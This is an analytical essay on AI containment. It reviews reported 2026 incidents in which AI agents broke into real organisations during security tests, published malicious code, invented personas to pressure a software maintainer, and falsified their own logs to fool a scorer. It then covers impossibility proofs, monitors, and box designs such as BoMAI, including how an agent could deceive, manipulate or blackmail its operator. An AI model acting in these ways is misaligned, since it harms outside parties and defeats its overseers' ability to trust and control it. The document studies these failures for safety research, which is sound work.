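OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own security tests. Anthropic published the results nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 runs where the model might have been able to get online. The six runs made up three incidents, because Claude attacked the same company in four of them.

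In each run, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a partner company's test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding. The models therefore had no barrier to defeat, and they used basic methods to get into the organisations' systems.

Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
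- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a developer that runs tests on this scale should expect rare failures to happen. The figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often containment fails, because the six runs shared a cause and Anthropic's search had missed some transcripts.

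Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August, along with a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Anthropic later reported that the search had found the same four incidents, covering seven runs, and no others of similar severity.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It changed that explanation in the later report, after further analysis, concluding that the models had been reckless and had shown "biased reasoning" by interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue.

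Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack. Adding clues that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also now looks less encouraging, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it.

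### Misconduct with permission to go online

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported its own case in August. It had deliberately given AI agents internet access while they tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI stresses in its *Incident Report* that no agent escaped its sandbox. The agents used their permitted access to take actions that nobody had authorised.

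AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This was a real attempt to persuade a human gatekeeper, though the gatekeeper was protecting a software project rather than containing the agent. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, had prevented harm.

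Some of the instructions wrongly suggested to the agents that the challenge had no permitted solution. That may have encouraged them to break the rules, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents also broke the rules when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

In this case, a model with ordinary safety training took harmful actions on the open internet in a substantial share of runs. A sandbox without internet access would have prevented those actions unless the agents had found a way out, so the case shows why a barrier is useful. It doesn't show whether agents can get through one.

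### A hardened network

In December, AISI published a better test of whether more capable systems find more routes. It used a simulated company network, Zero Energy, which had strong security controls and whose builders had not deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth stopped by an unrelated fault.

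Progress was fast. A model first beat AISI's small, weakly defended network only in April. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026), AISI had expected its hardest test to last much longer.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The lack of defenders matters most for containment, because alarms are one of the keepers' main advantages. A company network must also let many people and programs work together, which gives an attacker more to explore than a strict box would. The result still shows that a newer model can find routes through a carefully designed system where an older one fails, which is consistent with the third premise, but under these conditions it doesn't show that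 the models could escape from a well-guarded box.

### How long it took to notice

Containment has to give the people overseeing an AI enough time to react, so how long it took anyone to understand what was happening matters as much as the escape.

| Case | Start of the unauthorised activity | When the organisation recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About seven months |
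| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | April | 24 July | About three months |
| OpenAI, first successful internet access | By 26 May | 20 July | About eight weeks |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Three days |

The table's date for OpenAI's first internet access is when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. One of its teams had seen part of the activity in May, but that observation didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage.

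The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. The incidents might have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not gone back through its records. Other developers may not have searched as carefully, so the number of known escapes is a minimum.

AISI reacted fastest once alerted, containing its incident within about an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, after the agents had been misbehaving for days. An hour would also be too slow against a system that could do irreversible damage in minutes.

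### Evidence for the low rating

The incidents support the premise that useful channels become escape routes. OpenAI's agents needed software packages, and they used the service that supplied those packages to reach the internet and one another. Many sandboxes relied on the same service, so its flaws were also a common cause of failure across them.

The 2026 escapes are strong evidence for two of the three kinds of unforeseen route. Anthropic's open connection was a known danger that people had failed to check. OpenAI's package service had a familiar kind of flaw that nobody had found. Neither case involved a route beyond human imagination, so the incidents add little support for the most speculative part of the argument, though they show that a system can escape without such a route.

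The message board comes closest to being an unforeseen escape route. The leaks Lampson described all needed an accomplice, and OpenAI's agents acted as one another's accomplices. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardened network alone, but one of its agents reproduced an attack on Hugging Face that another agent had discovered. A developer that runs thousands of copies of a model in neighbouring sandboxes therefore has to stop them from communicating with each other, as well as keep each one off the internet.

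The repair in early July also counts against containment. OpenAI found a hole and closed it, as security engineers normally do, but the agents got back online the day after testing resumed because other routes were still open.

Like the system in Babcock and colleagues' *Super Mario Brothers* example, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems around their test to get a better score, and they learned to falsify parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found such changes in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All were small, and the agents' stated aim was always to deceive the automatic scorer. Even small changes make the logs less accurate, and a test environment is supposed to provide accurate logs.

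### Evidence against it

These test environments were much less strict than they could have been. OpenAI's sandboxes shared a complicated service that was connected to the internet, and many of them used the same credentials. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. It believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. On that view, the incidents are a reason to isolate test environments properly rather than give up on containment.

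OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand and believed it was secure, so a critic could argue that the design looks careless only in hindsight. But a much simpler sandbox might not have failed. Removing the package service, for example, would have closed the route the agents used, though it would also have made some tasks harder to run.

The developers had also switched off safeguards used in their products, to measure how dangerous the models could be. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

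These results show that the defences together can be much stronger than they were in July. They are weaker evidence for containment itself, because instructions and monitoring belong mainly to alignment and oversight. If a test environment is safe only when the system inside follows instructions, the environment itself adds little protection.

The developers also did not find a model with a secret plan of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's case is less clear, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group. But even the group's efforts arose from the test, so the incidents are a poor analogy for a superintelligence that wants to be free.

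The lack of a hidden goal could make the incidents look better or worse for containment. A model that is only trying to pass a test may stop once its task is possible, so developers can reduce the danger by fixing their tests. But a model whose goal was to escape would probably have left fewer traces than these agents, which posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a message board. Developers took weeks to understand these agents even though they were hardly hiding from people, so they might take longer to understand agents that tried to hide.

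An agent can evidently try to break out when an ordinary task becomes impossible, even if nobody has told it to hack anything. The models in the incidents did have orders to hack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out an attack. However, OpenAI traced the first signs of trouble to training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet needed files from the internet, couldn't get them and tried to break through the package service.

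### What the incidents mean for the ranking

The incidents are much better evidence that containment can fail than that it is the weakest strategy, because oversight and alignment also failed. OpenAI's staff received several warnings and still let the agents continue or return. All the Anthropic models in the three incidents the company reported in July had been through safety training, but most continued their attacks.

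Anthropic tested several new monitors on its incidents and found that those that block actions as they happen worked reliably. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The concern about human guards therefore also applies to AI monitors that rely on the model's own account of events.

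Observers disagree about how much the problem requires beyond ordinary security work. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticises OpenAI for treating its problem as mostly prosaic. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

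The researchers' view fits the facts better than either extreme. Better configuration would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and a simpler test environment might have prevented OpenAI's. But AISI's December result suggests that a design that contains one model may not contain another released a few months later.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment, shut down the family of models involved and restricted access to their weights. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in this kind of training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. In late August, its largest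 planned run of this kind of training was still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research, which illustrate the trade-off between security and usefulness.

Anthropic paused its security tests and then introduced a system that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved its high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. It also asked outside testers to follow several rules:

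- keep tests off the internet by default, and verify this before every test;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins;
- make sure that every task has a solution;
- tell the model what it must not do, instead of telling it what is impossible.

The last rule addresses the open internet connection. The statement "You do not have internet access" became false when someone made a mistake, and the models could take it as evidence that everything they reached was simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would have remained clear despite the mistake.

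AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It says containment should work even if a model chooses to test the limits.

All three kept using containment, with tighter test environments and more monitoring, and the two companies also changed how they train their models. OpenAI delayed training, and Anthropic called for a coordinated way to control the pace of AI development. These two responses go further because both involve building powerful systems more slowly until the safeguards improve.

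### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission investigate and fine AI developers. As Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission's AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early December, the European Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. It could eventually fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. A credible threat of such fines would give developers more reason to pay for containment that protects outsiders as well as themselves.

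The AI Act may not cover these incidents, however, because it exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Stanciuc describes an argument that it does, because a company could have failed in its duty to assess risks even though the failure happened during internal research. If the exemption does cover such tests, the Act will put little pressure on developers to contain new models when they know least about what those models can do.

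## What the impossibility proofs establish

The 2026 escapes happened in flawed test environments, so they can't show that a better box would also fail. A mathematical proof could, and *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) offered one. Alfonseca and colleagues' revised version, published in a journal in 2021, argues that "total containment" is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate. Their theorem is correct, but it is about predicting harm, and it takes several more steps to reach a conclusion about boxes.

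### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten and stops obviously finishes, and one that counts upward with no stopping rule runs forever. Other cases are much harder to judge. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says no such number exists, so the program runs forever if the conjecture is true. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses a version of this search as an example because the conjecture is still unproved. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10^18, but the program might still stop after running for years.

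The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in the 1930s that no such procedure exists.

Suppose someone had a perfect predictor of whether a program will stop or run forever. A programmer could then write a program, Contrary, that runs the predictor on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. The predictor is wrong either way, so it wasn't perfect.

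The undecidability of the halting problem means that every method for telling whether programs stop fails on some programs, by giving a wrong answer or none. People can still tell whether many programs stop.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define the harming problem as deciding, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people. They prove that no procedure can solve it:

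1. Suppose a procedure called Harm always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program T. Build a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anybody, and then does something known to harm people.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops.
4. Run Harm on the new program. The answer reveals whether T stops.
5. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

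If T were a search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, Harm's output for a few lines of code would settle a famous problem in number theory.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a system can simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, is complex enough to include any program. They conclude that no algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

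"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines a superintelligence as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". By this definition, even a computer sealed in concrete isn't contained, because the concrete blocks harmless actions too. The result therefore means that no algorithm can block every harmful action while allowing every harmless one.

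The 2021 version is even less of an argument against containment, because it starts from the assumption that people can already "perfectly contain" a superintelligence. The question is then whether experts could verify that it is safe to release. If they can't, the natural response is to keep it contained.

### Any program, or this one

The theorem shows only that no procedure can work for every program, a limit that even Yampolskiy notes. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes this its main objection. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

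Alfonseca and colleagues give an example that has since come to illustrate the same point. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before stopping. No general procedure can recognise busy beavers, but people can settle some cases with enough work. In 2021, nobody knew whether the record-holder among five-state machines, which writes 4,098 symbols, was a busy beaver. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it was.

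The assumption about simulating any program is meant to close this gap, but CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A system that can run any program also doesn't have to do so. People can work through any program by hand with pencil and paper, but this doesn't make them unpredictable in principle. A programmable calculator can run any program that fits in its memory, but its owner can be sure it won't send an email because it has no network connection.

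Yampolskiy accepts that designers could avoid the problem in theory but doubts that they will in practice. A large machine-learning conference might draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100, which suggests that about 1 percent of researchers work on safety. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, Yampolskiy argues, they would have only about a 9 percent chance of building the first general AI. In the other 91 percent of cases, everyone would have to deal with an arbitrary AI, one not designed for safety.

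These numbers are very rough, and the meaning of "arbitrary" changes during the argument. A system that careless people build is still one particular system, and the theorem doesn't prove that it can't be checked. Yampolskiy's argument supports a more modest worry, that the system may be too complicated for anyone to check in the time available. CSER agrees that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

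### Machines that always stop

Turing's proof concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. A program on a real computer has a finite number of possible states, so if it runs long enough without stopping, it must repeat one and is then in a loop. In principle, a checker could watch the program until it either stops or repeats a state.

This is hopeless in practice, because even a machine with 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 characters of text, has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

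Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI that always stops. A single pass through an ordinary neural network already does, since it consists of a fixed number of steps such as additions and multiplications. A checker could therefore try every possible input, although there are about 10^301 possible texts of only 125 characters. An AI agent runs its network in a loop, which removes the guarantee, but forcing the agent to stop after a set number of steps restores it. The journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Halting ensures that a correct answer about whether the system is aligned is computable, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that computing it may be unmanageable and that the answer may be that the system is misaligned.

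Pérez-Acle shows that limiting how long programs can run doesn't make checking them quick either. Suppose every program must finish within a million steps. A programmer can write a new version of Contrary that runs the checker on its own code. If the checker approves, the program does the forbidden thing, and otherwise it does nothing. Any checker that answers well before the limit is wrong about this program. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, at eight time limits. The checker that ran the program for the whole limit was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

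This result favors containment. In the worst case, a test that is always right takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden action if it occurs, so a developer who can build the sandbox may not need the test.

### A checker that is always safe and sometimes useless

A checker can be safe without classifying every program correctly, because it can refuse any program it can't clear. Suppose the only possible harm is opening a bank's safe. A simple text checker could approve a program only if its code contains no instruction to open the safe. A simple trial checker could run each program in isolation for a million steps and approve only those that finish by then without trying to open the safe.

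| Program | Is it harmful? | Text checker | Trial checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two numbers and stops | No | Approves | Approves |
| Simulates the weather for two million steps and stops | No | Approves | Refuses |
| Opens the safe if 2 + 2 = 5, then stops | No | Refuses | Approves |
| Opens the safe if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture | Only if the conjecture is false | Refuses | Refuses |
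| Opens the safe immediately | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |

Neither checker ever approves a harmful program, but each refuses some harmless ones. The bank can approve a program if either checker does, which is just as safe and more useful. It can keep adding checkers this way, but it will always refuse some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle proves that every checker that never approves a harmful program also refuses some harmless program not much longer than the checker itself. That program searches for a proof that the checker approves it, and opens the safe if it finds one. A checker that never approves harmful programs never approves this one, so the program never opens the safe and is harmless.

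Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But all the errors can be refusals of safe machines. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, takes this approach by admitting only programs it can prove safe.

How much this caution limits a checker depends on the programs. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Cautious methods reached a verdict on the safety of 98.2 percent of them and were never wrong. But in another experiment on small machines, a crude rule like the text checker's approved 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states and only 47.3 percent of those with five. Both results are weak evidence about AI, because tiny programs are easy to check and programs as awkward as Contrary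 are rare unless somebody writes them deliberately, which a hostile superintelligence might do.

How much usefulness is lost also depends on what the bank needs. A checker that refuses every program that can open the safe is fine for a bank that wants weather forecasts, but useless for one that wants software to run the safe. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper doesn't need a verdict on every program, only a checkable list that includes everything it has to allow and nothing harmful. The trade-off between safety and usefulness is therefore worst when the useful actions look much like the harmful ones. For example, a safe battery recipe from an oracle may differ from a dangerous one in a single step.

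Melo and colleagues suggest a similar approach for an AI's answers. A judging program checks each answer and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. Every answer released then meets the program's criteria, though the AI becomes somewhat less useful. They admit that the main difficulty is writing the judging program.

### Blocking without predicting

Most boxes restrict what a program can do, without predicting whether it will cause harm. For example, an engineer can remove the network card, which keeps the program off the network whatever it tries to do. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out a procedure that can determine, for every program, whether it will ever try to use the network.

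The box can also watch for forbidden actions and block them as they happen. Pérez-Acle proves that watching will catch every program that opens the safe, though it can never show that a program will never open it. Leaks are harder to detect. In his model, a program keeps a secret if it publishes the same report whatever the secret is. If it publishes something with one secret and has published nothing so far with another, an observer can't tell whether the second run has finished or is just slow. No general procedure can confirm every leak, let alone every case in which a secret is safe. Keepers can still limit a leak by capping how much the program may publish.

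Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, challenges the theorem with a different kind of leak. Suppose a program writes a secret into its memory, erases it and then gives a harmless answer. Its output matches that of a program that never touched the secret, but anyone watching its memory could have read the secret. Containment therefore depends on how a machine computes as well as on what it outputs. Alfonseca and colleagues support their view with Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting result that covers only properties of a program's input and output. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable.

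This objection is sound but doesn't help the case for containment much, because Alfonseca and colleagues also give the direct proof above, which doesn't use Rice's theorem. Fox's example weakens one step of that proof, since running T "in isolation" may not be harmless if somebody can observe the machine. Pérez-Acle avoids this problem by counting only one visible action as harmful. Fox still expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of Yudkowsky's AI-box games, but those games test persuasion, which has little to do with computability.

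The impossibility proofs don't settle what to do about the channel that a useful system has to keep, and neither does blocking. They treat harm as a single known instruction, such as opening a safe. When a gatekeeper reviews a forty-step chemistry procedure, the hard part is predicting what would happen if a laboratory followed it, and that would be hard even if every program were certain to halt.

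### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that building AI that always stops doesn't solve the problem of verifying its safety. People can check one fixed, finite system in principle, though the work may be unmanageable. But a system that rewrites its own code becomes a different system, and no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a safety property will survive the next change, so a lasting guarantee is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

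This theorem is also about a general procedure, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular change is safe. Keepers could forbid all changes, or pause the system and check it again after each one. Gumbau Mezquita argues that boxing and options like these each sacrifice generality, speed or certainty. For boxing, this means the familiar loss of usefulness.

None of these results justifies ranking containment below the other strategies. Melo and colleagues apply the same mathematics to alignment and find that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI will always act on the values its makers intended. Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to oversight, arguing that an AI able to fully check another general AI would be just as hard to check. Containment may even have a slight advantage, since removing a network card works without anyone having to determine the system's goals or predict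 its behaviour.

The theorem rules out a perfect scanner for harmful programs, and no advance in AI will change that. But it doesn't rule out reliable containment of a restricted system. Suppose an AI may only submit programs in a language limited to arithmetic, a fixed table of data and loops with a set number of repetitions. Every such program stops, and none can open a file or use a network. The checker only has to confirm that a program is in that language. Containment is then as reliable as the hardware and the software that runs the language, although people could still misuse the numbers the programs produce.

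Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted systems because they expect that solving problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change will require a system with powerful sensors and no such restrictions. They may be right, but this is an unproven judgement about usefulness.

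## The strongest designs for a box

The impossibility proofs don't rule out a good enough box for one particular system. Four proposals describe such a box in some detail, and each rejects or works around a different part of the argument against boxing. Some writers, unlike most of these designers, would make containment the main strategy.

### The case for putting containment first

Defenders of containment argue first that it is concrete. An AI system can do harm only by affecting the world, so engineers can work through the channels it might use, such as cables, radio signals, staff and the answers it gives. They can measure whether a wall blocks a signal, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a system's goals are good, and people disagree about what good goals would be.

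Defenders also argue that containment is useful even when it is incomplete. An incomplete box still delays the system and may set off an alarm when it tries to leave. They see partial alignment as more dangerous, because a system with partly wrong goals, once free, might pursue the wrong ones with all its ability and cause a catastrophe.

That comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a partly contained system that is still in its box against a partly aligned one that people have already released. If the partial box fails, the system that gets out may have goals that nobody has corrected. But the argument is right about the order of work, because a team can install a partial box now, which gives it a chance to discover that the system's goals are only partly right.

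*An AI-in-a-box success model*, an online essay defending boxed oracles, adds that more kinds of system would be safe as oracles than if released. This is because a free system needs acceptable goals in every situation it meets, while an oracle only needs to have no strong reason to put anything harmful in its answers. The author therefore hopes that a safe oracle will be much easier to build than an aligned system, but admits that the plan would be hard to carry out and might fail.

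The author considers hacking and persuasion manageable, and worries most about an oracle that offers plans that look good but contain hidden flaws serving its own ends. A stronger box does little to prevent this, because the plans leave through the permitted channel. The oracle has to have no motive to offer such plans, and making it short-sighted might be one way to achieve that.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside

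Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a short-sighted agent of this kind to address a problem with reinforcement learning. A capable enough system might get more reward by seizing control of the source of that reward, and stopping anyone who could interfere, than by doing its task.

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator answers with text and a reward between 0 and 1. A fixed number of these exchanges makes up an episode, and the agent chooses its actions only to maximise the current episode's reward. The operator can press a button to leave, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for the remaining exchanges.

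The safety argument has four steps:

1. The agent's only aim is reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves.
3. By then, the episode's rewards are final.
4. Nothing it could bring about outside would therefore increase its reward.

This box's walls remove the agent's reason to leave, whereas most boxes try to hold a system that may have one. The agent has no use for an escape route, so it matters much less whether a more capable system would find more of them. Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would keep working on its task even if it became omniscient and saw exactly how to take over.

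The agent also has to believe that the outside world is useless to it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nothing there could have raised their scores, because they were wrong about how the scorer worked. Cohen and colleagues worry that an agent could make a subtler mistake. Each reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory, and the agent might believe that its true reward is whatever number the memory eventually holds. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the box that later changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the truth does.

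To favour the true model of the world, BoMAI initially treats models as less likely the more memory they need during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells make a model about a thousand times less likely. Between episodes, a model can use unlimited memory at no penalty.

A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during the episode and updating it afterwards. A model in which rewards depend on later tampering should need more memory, because it has to compute what will happen outside before it can predict the rewards.

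Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if an episode's rewards don't depend on anything the agent's actions in that episode caused outside the box. By their safety theorem, the probability that the agent plans only with benign models from some episode onward approaches 1 as β approaches 0. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn a lot from it, which happens less and less often.

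These results depend on two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's candidate models include the true one. To ensure this, Cohen and colleagues let the candidates cover essentially every computable world, so BoMAI would have to simulate our entire world and many others. They call the design "wildly intractable", meaning no real computer could run it.

The other assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared successful AI agents on ten simulated control tasks. The widest layers of the agents' neural networks had 8 to 24 units for the three smallest tasks, and 400 and 1,600 for the two largest. Those two tasks are the same size by the measure used, so the fourfold difference in width suggests that the measure is crude. A better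 test would compare a task with a larger one that contains it.

The theorem also sets no limit on how many episodes must pass before the agent becomes safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That is reasonable, but the proof doesn't rule out the agent being dangerous in its first month.

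The design needs a room that no information can leave, and Cohen and colleagues describe one. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete boxes. A metal cage blocks radio signals, and the operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the installation erases the computer's memory and blows itself up with the operator inside, though Cohen and colleagues consider the job much safer than coal mining.

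They even ask whether the operator could send a signal by blocking neutrinos, and note that a human body stops only about one neutrino every few years. Vibration is a more serious problem, because something solid has to hold the glass box up. They suggest cancelling the vibrations and masking the rest with noise, but do not solve the engineering.

This is one of the best available replies to the premise about unforeseen routes. The room limits every physical way its designers know of that information can travel, so it doesn't depend on a list of tricks. It still relies on their knowledge being complete.

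When the door of the glass room opens, the operator leaves remembering what the agent wrote. The agent had no reason to plan for this, but it did have a reason to be convincing, because the operator chooses its reward. The operator may not be able to tell a convincing answer from a correct one. For example, an operator who asks for a battery recipe can't test it in the room before choosing the reward.

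Cohen and colleagues concede this but regard a wrong answer as an ordinary failure. People can test the recipe outside, learn why it fails, and return to ask for the best argument against the next one. Critics have also noticed that if the operator develops chest pains and asks whether to see a doctor, the agent earns more reward by saying "no", because a "yes" would end the episode.

A more serious worry about Cohen and colleagues' design is blackmail, where the agent threatens to cause damage outside the box unless it gets a high reward. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the box. This works if the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat, or does nothing at all.

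A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), suggests two variants that should produce more correct answers. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other scores the agent on how accurately the operator predicts events after reading its text, rather than on whether the operator likes the text.

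*An AI-in-a-box success model* proposes that people make the long-term plans and ask a short-sighted oracle only technical questions whose answers they can check quickly. For example, they might ask for a simple program that predicts share prices, and reward the oracle once the program has made money. The profits could pay for an enormous intelligence agency that finds everyone building a rival system. The author calls this plan "lame" and doesn't say how to stop the rivals, but the plan at least addresses the problem of other laboratories, which one secure box does not.

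The share-price example also breaks the condition that makes BoMAI safe. If the reward depends on the market, the oracle has a reason to influence the market. To keep that protection, operators have to choose the reward before anyone tries the program, when they know least about whether it works.

### A system too weak to break out

Turchin accepts that no box will hold a superintelligence and concentrates on preventing a boxed system from becoming one. His model is the nuclear power plant, whose engineers don't try to contain a nuclear explosion. They keep the chain reaction at a steady level so that no explosion starts. His design has four levels of defence, each with a counterpart in a plant:

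| Level | In a nuclear plant | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel and reactor design that limit the reaction | Goals and architecture that fail harmlessly |
| 2 | Rods that drop into the reactor when the reaction speeds up | Limits on ability, and circuit breakers that stop the system when it starts to improve itself or turn on its owners |
| 3 | A concrete building around the reactor | Isolation from the outside world |
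| 4 | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways to stop a system that has already escaped |

Boxing in the usual sense is only the third level. Turchin gives it about a 10 percent chance of stopping a hostile AI, and thinks that if people ever need it, they have probably failed already. The fourth level is even more speculative. It includes logical paradoxes meant to paralyse an escaped AI, and a second AI that people would activate to hunt the first.

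The design relies mostly on the second level, for two reasons. First, a boxed system would have trouble improving itself secretly, because the most effective improvements are also the easiest to see. Building a model of itself, for instance, would more than double its use of computing power, which operators can monitor. Second, a system can't hide its thoughts until it has decided to hide them, so the decision itself should be visible. It might be visible for only a millisecond, so another program would have to watch for it and trigger the shutdown. Operators could also plant decoys, such as fake source code, and stop any system that touches them.

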